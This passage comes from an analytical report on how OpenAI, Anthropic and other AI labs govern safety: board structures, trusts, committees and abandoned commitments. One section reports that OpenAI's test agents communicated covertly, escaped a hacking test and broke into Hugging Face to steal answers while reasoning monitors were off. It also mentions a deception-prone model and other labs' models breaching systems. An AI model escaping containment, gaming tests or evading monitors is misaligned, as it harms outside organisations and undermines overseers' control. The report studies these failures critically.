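The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI already had, not what it would acquire later. If the total grew tenfold in four years, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of it. OpenAI also never explained how it would measure the team's share.

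Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The report relied on about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the question or an account showing that it kept the promise.

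Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, one day before Google's annual developer conference. According to The Verge, an unnamed company representative acknowledged that staff had squeezed the model's safety review into a single week and called this "just not the best way to do it". A named spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners". The timing suggests that competition with Google mattered, but the evidence is only circumstantial.

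Former employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had made departing staff sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company had used shares, usually a way of keeping staff, to also discourage warnings from the people most likely to have something to report. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the threat.

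More departures followed, and OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics published in October 2026, lists four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years. Dissolving a team does not necessarily end its work, and OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026. But the 2024 events include several of the warning signs of an eroding safety culture and came within a year of a change in the board.

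### The restructuring of 2025

After asking for Altman's return, OpenAI's investors asked for a restructuring of its for-profit company. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 reportedly obtained the right to ask for their money back unless this happened within two years. In April 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, disclosed that its planned investment of up to $40 billion could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

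OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities on the public's behalf, and OpenAI needed them not to object. After "engagement and prompting" from both, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation. Investors got shares with no cap on their profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a 26 per cent stake and kept the power to choose the company's directors.

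The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI records the main conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through a special class of shares. Only the Foundation can decide to give those shares up, and it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change that would end its sole right to appoint directors.
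- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk limits would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

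These conditions go well beyond ordinary public benefit corporation law, which lets directors balance safety against profit and leaves enforcement to stockholders. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to court without owning any shares, so a public official, rather than the investors, oversees the people responsible for safety.

OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024 and that September made it an independent committee of the board with the power to delay releases, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Altman left the committee at that point. The 2025 agreement protects the committee's power to delay releases, which OpenAI could previously have revoked on its own. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

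The Foundation's stake has advantages and disadvantages for safety. Its control over directors doesn't depend on how many shares it owns, so it can keep that control even if its stake is diluted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, calculates that if all the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 paid for new shares, the Foundation's stake has already fallen to about 22 per cent. But how much the Foundation can spend on medical research and its other causes depends almost entirely on OpenAI's share price, so, like the Danish foundations, it now has a charitable reason to want a profitable company.

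### Has the committee used its power?

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and had caused many other delays by asking for more information before a final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

Not For Private Gain, which published this testimony in its review of OpenAI's compliance, points out that outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A two-week delay to an unimportant model would prove little. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive. The testimony still has some value as evidence, because Kolter gave it under oath and most boards that claim to put safety first cannot point to a single delay.

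OpenAI's most prominent decision to withhold a model seems to have come from its managers. In September 2026 the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, after researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and was more prone to deception than earlier models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and credited OpenAI for it, but argued that a private company shouldn't be making such choices.

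Normally Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group of employees. The committee can then intervene as a second check, though it may seldom have to if the first one works.

A more serious limitation is that the committee has few resources. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Under the agreement with California, the company must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore have its own investigators if the Foundation's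 directors insisted.

### Who sits on the two boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Not For Private Gain found that six of them have business ties to OpenAI or its market.

| Foundation director | Background | On the company's board too? | Business tie the critics identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor, chair | Chief executive of Sierra | Yes | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
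| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Quora is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes | Firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Yes | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Yes | BNY is a customer |
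| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Doctor and former foundation head | Yes | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general and intelligence chief | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Yes | None |
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning | No | None |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | No | Joined after the critics' count |

Altman is the only employee on either board, so most of the directors are independent by the usual definition. But a customer may want new models quickly and cheaply, and a data-centre investor wants demand for computing power to grow. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman, D'Angelo and Brockman all owned shares in the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreement with California. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors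 on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The overlap extends to the safety committee. When OpenAI made it independent in 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, and all but Kolter now sit on the company's board as well.

OpenAI added Vélez and Vince to both boards on 21 July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. They fit the suspicion that financiers gradually replace people who understand the technology, though the Foundation appointed them, not the investors. Vince is a former chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs, and so has more experience of rare, very large losses than most directors. Both run large banks, which may leave them little time for OpenAI.

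Seven weeks later the Foundation appointed Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Choosing someone with these views suggests that the board wanted more than reassurance.

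The appointment also fulfilled OpenAI's promise to California that, by late October, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. The memorandum refers to a "current" director, which suggests that someone would step down from the company's board. OpenAI added a new person instead, so none of the nine had to leave. The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by critics of the company, accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

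### The escape in July 2026

On the day it announced its two new bankers, OpenAI also disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked another company. The test measured how well AI agents could hack. The agents found an unknown flaw in an outside supplier's software that OpenAI was running, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI's staff had seen beforehand:

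- **May.** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. A team noticed but didn't understand the significance.
- **27 June.** Employees investigating suspicious activity traced it to the hacking test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- **4 July.** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, wiping the message board in the process, and restarted the hacking tests three days later.
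- **Mid-July.** About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

OpenAI's technical report confirmed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The decision in June resembles NASA's treatment of the shuttle's foam, but OpenAI is not known to have faced a deadline like NASA's, and its employees may simply have underestimated the agents.

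Cost may also explain why the automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these tests. OpenAI said it had concentrated them on the work it thought riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new, wider monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checks. A lab could save a lot by leaving the monitors off, but there is no evidence that anyone left them off to save money.

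The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, because one of the models involved was already on the market and the more capable one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee also has a broader right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which might cover such tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right. OpenAI also has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

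OpenAI handled the aftermath better. According to Fortune (2026), other AI executives at first complained that it was revealing too little, and Brockman avoided reporters' questions. But the company put its inquiry under the safety committee's oversight and brought in outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI (2026) says it also tightened controls "at the cost of research velocity" and regularly briefed the committee on them. California's attorney general still opened an investigation.

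In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Those cases were less serious and came from mistakes in setting up the tests. Still, three companies with very different boards and owners had the same kind of failure within months, which makes it harder to blame any one company's governance.

### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

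OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and held back other work until it met stricter security rules. OpenAI said this had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain, but paused training of its most advanced models again in September and then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

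OpenAI made the first of these pauses without waiting for its main rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it had no need to pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out. Both companies were preparing to go public. A simple theory of investor pressure or of racing would predict that OpenAI would keep going. But it had just suffered a public scandal and risked new regulation, so caution was also in its own interest.

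Altman's decision not to list the company in 2026 is weaker evidence. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman said that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He added that the company felt no pressure to list. But *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) points out that the target was already 2027 in June, when the reported reason was that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. Safety may have become a further reason to wait, but it was not the reason for the 2027 date. The company could also afford to wait, having raised $122 billion in March.

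OpenAI has been less willing to bind itself. In its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release, the company promises to review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated it for 17 months. The framework still contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, although OpenAI had just put its Astra model in that category for hacking. In May the company published a second, narrower document to comply with Californian and European law, which leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the promises in this second document but not those in the framework, and laws of this kind give companies a reason to promise less.

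In August OpenAI asked California to make its AI safety law stricter, a year after lobbying against the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives, and stricter rules would bind OpenAI either way.

### Investors, employees, Altman and rivals

Investors' influence is clearest in the changes to OpenAI's structure. They attached deadlines to their funding, and OpenAI removed its cap on profits before those deadlines passed. But they did not end the nonprofit's control, because two public officials could block the deal. SoftBank also couldn't force an earlier listing when its shares fell in June 2026 on news that OpenAI would list later than expected.

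There is much less evidence that investors asked OpenAI to test less. Such a request might never become public, but the Musk trial revealed many internal documents, and Musk's lawyers would have had good reason to show the jury an investor demanding a rushed release. The known shortcuts seem to have come from inside the company. Managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, a launch date left little time for the GPT-4o review, and employees let the hacking tests continue.

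Employees' influence has worked both for and against safety at OpenAI. In 2023 they had more power than the directors and used it to bring back a chief executive whom the board did not trust, no doubt partly to protect their shares. When safety researchers left in 2024, OpenAI lost people who might have objected later. But researchers' concerns also led the company to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. What staff want may therefore matter as much as what investors want, and it depends on whom the company hires and keeps.

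Altman's role is the hardest to separate from the others. He was chief executive during both the broken promise of 2023 and the pauses of 2026, with largely the same investors behind him. The main change in between was new evidence of danger, including an attack by OpenAI's own models. This pattern fits sincere disagreement about risk better than constant investor pressure, although more cash and more attention from regulators would also have made caution easier. That is not very comforting, because a lab that becomes careful only after an accident has no protection against one too large to recover from.

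A stock market listing would test the arrangement again. Public stockholders could not replace the directors as long as the Foundation keeps its special shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those shares and the safety committee's contract would both remain in place after a listing.

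## Anthropic: the trust, the founders and the stock market listing

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety. The founders tried from early on to stop investors from controlling the board, and the November 2026 listing strengthened those limits. The public can now buy a share of Anthropic's profits but cannot elect a director over the founders' objections. In the same year, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise and took on enormous bills for computing power.

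### Five classes of share

In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted five classes of common stock in the company's filing, only one of which was for sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of its prospectus, sets out the rights of each class.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
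| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | One per share; together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
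| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). One of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own. The founders' 50.1 per cent is enough to decide the three seats filled by general vote.

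The founders' percentage of the vote is fixed. Most founders lose voting power as their companies issue new shares, but Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that selling more Class A stock does not affect the Class F majority. The founders vote as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders, so a serious disagreement among the founders would give investors real power.

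Investors had more formal influence before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that those with preferred shares, the kind that venture capital funds usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders in September 2026 to approve the founders' special stock. Investors therefore went from one guaranteed seat to none just as they were about to put in more money than ever. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which investors gradually take over a mission-led company. It fits the "superstakeholder" version of amoral drift somewhat better, because the founders and employees gained the votes.

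Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has disappeared, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* This will make it slower to replace the whole board. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that the trust will effectively run the company from then on.

### A vote to delay a model

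Suppose a new model does badly on a test for deception. The trust's directors want to hold it back for three months, but the founders think the test is faulty. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the delay cost a tenth of that, the company would lose $1.7 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of its $1.5 trillion value at listing. But if the share price fell by 5 per cent on the news, stockholders, including the staff, would lose $75 billion on paper.

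1. **The question has to reach the board.** The trustees themselves have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI notes. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit rule leaving the release of a dangerous model to the board. Unless the directors have already told managers to ask them, the managers could release the model first.
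2. **The directors vote.** With every seat filled, the trust's directors win by four votes to three. But one of their seats fell empty in May 2026 and was still empty on 7 October, according to loops. The vote would then have been three all, and under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. Dario Amodei, who is both chief executive and a founder, could have released the model.
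3. **The founders respond.** They cannot dismiss the trust's directors, and replacing the other three would not change the result. Their legal option is to change or end the trust, which would take other people's votes as well as their own.
4. **The board responds.** If the managers refuse to comply, the directors can replace them. The founders' votes do not protect their jobs. Employees might then threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

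The trust's directors have the formal power to delay a model against the founders' wishes. To use it, they need to hear about the problem in time, fill all their seats, and be willing to risk losing the people who run the company. A board could meet the first two conditions with little effort by requiring that certain test results go to the directors before any release and by filling vacancies quickly.

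### Who can end the trust

Published accounts disagree about who can overrule the trust, largely because they describe different dates.

- **The charter from 2023.** Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that, from November 2024, holders of 85 per cent of the voting stock could approve a change. An alternative route required the support of 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.
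- **Fried and Reiter, 2026.** Their "kill switch" is a vote by a large majority of stockholders, which matches the older charter.
- **7 October 2026.** After reading the charter that Anthropic had amended in September, loops found nothing in it that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent. Any way of ending the trust against its will therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.
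- **28 October 2026.** After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.
- **19 November 2026.** Stokel-Walker reported that changing the structure required substantial agreement from several parties.

For the listed company, Mowshowitz's account is the better guide. Class A stockholders have only 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so they can't reach a majority without the founders. Even with the founders' support, reaching a threshold of 85 per cent would require about 70 per cent of the Class A votes. If some changes need a separate vote of Class A stockholders, investors could still block a change to the trust, but that vote wouldn't let them make one.

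This changes Fried and Reiter's argument for a kill switch, which was that investors should be able to remove guardians who harmed the company for no good reason. At Anthropic, the people with the most influence over the switch now include the managers whom the trust is supposed to oversee. If the founders care more about safety than investors do, as they may, the change is an improvement. But the public most needs the trust if the danger comes from the founders' own judgement, and the trust is weakest in that case.

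Employees are the remaining check. Class E stock carries no right to profits, but employees usually own ordinary shares too, so they still have a financial interest. During OpenAI's crisis, the chief executive and a loyal staff defeated the board without any legal right to do so, and Anthropic has given a similar coalition a legal way to do it.

The OpenAI Foundation's power over directors is more secure than the trust's, because only the Foundation can give up that power and it must warn California's attorney general first. Anthropic was never a charity and has no comparable agreement. If the trust lost its special share, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the rules about its public benefit purpose, KSL reports, but only stockholders can enforce those rules in court.

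The trust has a different advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, because its special share has no financial value. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5 per cent of its stock, worth around $75 billion at the listing, into a charitable fund. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this fund is separate from the trust. The trustees therefore have no charitable budget that would shrink if they delayed a product.

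### How the trust has used its powers

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised that five financially disinterested trustees would gain power over the board until they chose a majority of its directors. The trust was slow to use that power. It gained the right to choose a second director in July 2024 and a third that November, but did not fill those seats until May 2025 and February 2026. Its directors became a majority on 14 April 2026, when its fourth appointee, Vas Narasimhan, joined. They lost that majority in May, little more than a month later, when Jay Kreps, its first appointee, resigned.

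The trust has also struggled to keep its seats filled. Two of the five original trustees had left by April 2024, and the trust did not replace either until June 2025. One seat was vacant again when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. A body meant for rare emergencies needs to be complete before one happens, though it must be hard to find people who know the subject, have no stake in any AI company and want the job.

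| | 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustees | Paul Christiano, AI alignment researcher; Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Neil Buddy Shah, global health; Kanika Bahl, global development; Zach Robinson, charity manager | Neil Buddy Shah, chair; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former head of the US central bank; Christopher Stubbs, astrophysicist; one vacancy |
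| Directors | Dario and Daniela Amodei, founders; Yasmin Razavi, venture investor; Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants for AI policy work | Dario and Daniela Amodei; Yasmin Razavi; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, former White House official; Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis; one vacancy in October |

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the outside lawyers who helped to draft the arrangement, called the trustees "experts in AI and ethics". None of the four trustees in late 2026 had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right, though the new trustees have some relevant experience. Bernanke learned about tail risk when he led the central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs advises the American government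 on defence technology and should be able to question a test result. Christiano, the original trustee with the most direct expertise, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

A trustee's move to a senior job at Anthropic raises a different concern. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, became a trustee in January 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He may have been the best candidate, and there is no evidence that he went easy on Anthropic as a trustee. But trustees who can hope for a senior job at the company are less disinterested than the trust's design assumes. Requiring trustees to wait a few years before taking such a job would address this concern.

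Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote, according to Zinner. Before choosing a new trustee, they must notify the board's nominating committee. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally expects independent directors to run such committees, but it exempts companies that have a controlling holder. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. She therefore learns in advance who may join the body that oversees her. She can't veto a candidate on that basis, but trustees who wanted to appoint someone likely to challenge management would have to be prepared for objections.

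Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that were still undisclosed on 22 October. According to loops, Anthropic must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. No public record shows the trust blocking anything, but as with OpenAI's committee, outsiders cannot tell how much that means.

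Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan trained as a doctor and runs a company that must prove its products safe before selling them, which is useful experience for judging a lab. But both members are busy and neither is an AI researcher, so the committee will depend heavily on what managers tell it. Boeing set up a safety committee after the 737 MAX crashes, and managers briefed it regularly, but workers still left the bolts out of the door plug.

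### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised in advance to pause if a model became more capable than the safeguards allowed for, so that nobody would have to argue for a pause while rivals were gaining.

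The policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because the company could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. But shortly before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for this stricter level of safeguards so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders who already had access to the relevant systems.

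On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that did not commit it to pausing unilaterally. The company now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, that no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone, and that governments had shown little interest in requiring them of everyone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, denied to TIME that the company was giving in to commercial pressure.

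These reasons are plausible, and the first nearly restates the race between rivals. But that reason was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026 its models were much closer to the point where keeping the promise would be expensive. The new condition is also easy to avoid, because Anthropic decides for itself whether it is leading and whether the danger is significant. On the other hand, a vague threshold can lead a company to argue about definitions instead of reducing risks, and regular risk reports give outsiders something to check.

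The change came twelve days after Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion, but the timing is weak evidence of investor pressure. Amoral drift predicts steps like this soon after funding rounds, but the timing would look the same if Anthropic had concluded that its rivals would never make similar promises. A policy of this kind also takes months to write, and the $30 billion made a pause easier to afford. Investors elected only one director at the time, and no public document or testimony shows an investor asking for the change.

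### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same week, Anthropic refused the US Department of Defense's demand to use its models for any lawful purpose. The department had given it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human control. In response, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might endanger military systems, and President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

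The contract was worth little to a company that would soon earn billions of dollars a month. The label was a much bigger threat because it could scare off other businesses that worked with the military, and Anthropic's executives told the court that the company could lose billions of dollars. Reuters reported that some investors wanted Anthropic to calm the dispute, but it did not withdraw its two exceptions. If the report is right, this is a rare known case of investors pressing a frontier lab over a matter of principle.

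The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk revenue under pressure, but weaker evidence that they would delay a model. It was about what a customer could do with a finished product, and Anthropic's public stand won it admirers among consumers and its own staff. A quiet three-month delay would bring far less credit, and a rival could use the time to take the lead.

### Slowing down together

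In August 2026 Anthropic declined to follow OpenAI in pausing some of its training. In September it called for the industry to slow development of the most advanced AI. Its prospectus, filed in October, is consistent with both positions. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but will slow down only if they do too.

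The theory of a race between rivals predicts this call from a company that is worried about the danger but unwilling to lose. Self-interest could also produce it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, and a company that has lost ground can gain from a rule that slows everyone. Anthropic's motives matter less if the rule is a good one. But a company that makes its own caution depend on a general agreement can keep racing until there is one. OpenAI's pauses that summer showed that a lab could stop some of its work alone without collapsing.

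### What the new investors paid for

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, when it raised another $65 billion. On 17 November it planned to sell 825 million shares in its listing, at between $70 and $78 each. According to Anthropic (2026), it sold 980 million at $83 a day later, and the banks managing the sale took up an option to buy 147 million more. Axios had suggested that the company's legal form might put investors off, but buyers evidently wanted the stock anyway. Nobody can know what investors would have paid for shares in an otherwise identical company with ordinary voting rights.

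According to Zinner, Anthropic will keep about $117 billion in proceeds, including those from a separate sale to suppliers. It already had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and had earned more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year from October 2026. The company could therefore delay a model by three months without any risk of missing a payment.

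The longer term is more worrying. Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and related buildings and equipment. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company must keep growing very quickly to pay these bills, which fall due whether or not it has released a new model. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. This financial pressure can influence a release date even if no director represents an investor.

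According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus. But Mowshowitz, who wants labs to do more about safety, thinks Anthropic plays down in the prospectus both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. Anthropic also missed a chance to protect its directors. If it had warned stockholders bluntly that the directors might one day withhold a very profitable model, stockholders would have found it harder to complain later that they hadn't been told.

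Public investors have had only a few weeks to exert influence. The founders' votes protect them from dismissal by stockholders, but their employees' shares can still lose value.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On the day Anthropic set the price of its shares, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The main charge was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so the number of signatures is little evidence of what they think Anthropic should do instead.

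The prospectus supports the charge that Anthropic is racing its rivals. Mowshowitz says the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning building AI that does the work of improving AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Building the technology does not prove that the company's fears about it are insincere, but investors have now funded the work.

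Anthropic's defence has changed little since its founding. It argues that other companies will develop powerful AI whatever it does, so it is better to have careful developers among the leaders, where they can study the most capable models and influence the rules. Its safety research and its refusal to give way to the Pentagon are evidence that safety is more than a slogan for the company. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law" among the company's goals, which reflects its view that no lab can solve the problem alone. Anthropic plans to publish the report annually, twice as often as Delaware requires, and this one ends with a commentary by the trust, but Anthropic set the goals and assessed its own progress.

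The defence depends on what would happen without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Its 2023 policy did spread, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within a year. But Anthropic's commercial success has probably also drawn more money into the race and given rivals a reason to hurry. The argument can also justify almost any speed as long as a less careful competitor exists. The promise to pause was Anthropic's answer to that objection, but the replacement lets the company judge when to stop.

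The critics' phrase has a weakness too, because it sets an absolute standard that perhaps no frontier lab would meet. An employee, customer or regulator cannot use it to judge whether Anthropic is more or less careful than the other labs.

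## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the ties between AI companies and their suppliers

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no mission guardian, meaning a body like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust that can overrule the owners. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also rent computing power to Anthropic. This could give them influence over a rival that does have a guardian.

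### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy after Google bought the London lab for $600 million in 2014. They argued that DeepMind needed the same legal structure as a nonprofit, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid*. In 2021, co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. Fudzilla reports that he also said an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

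Google had little reason to agree, because it already owned the lab. Ben & Jerry's got its independent directors as a condition of its sale, when its owners could still refuse to sell. Hassabis had also set a condition, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, but DeepMind had no independent body to enforce it.

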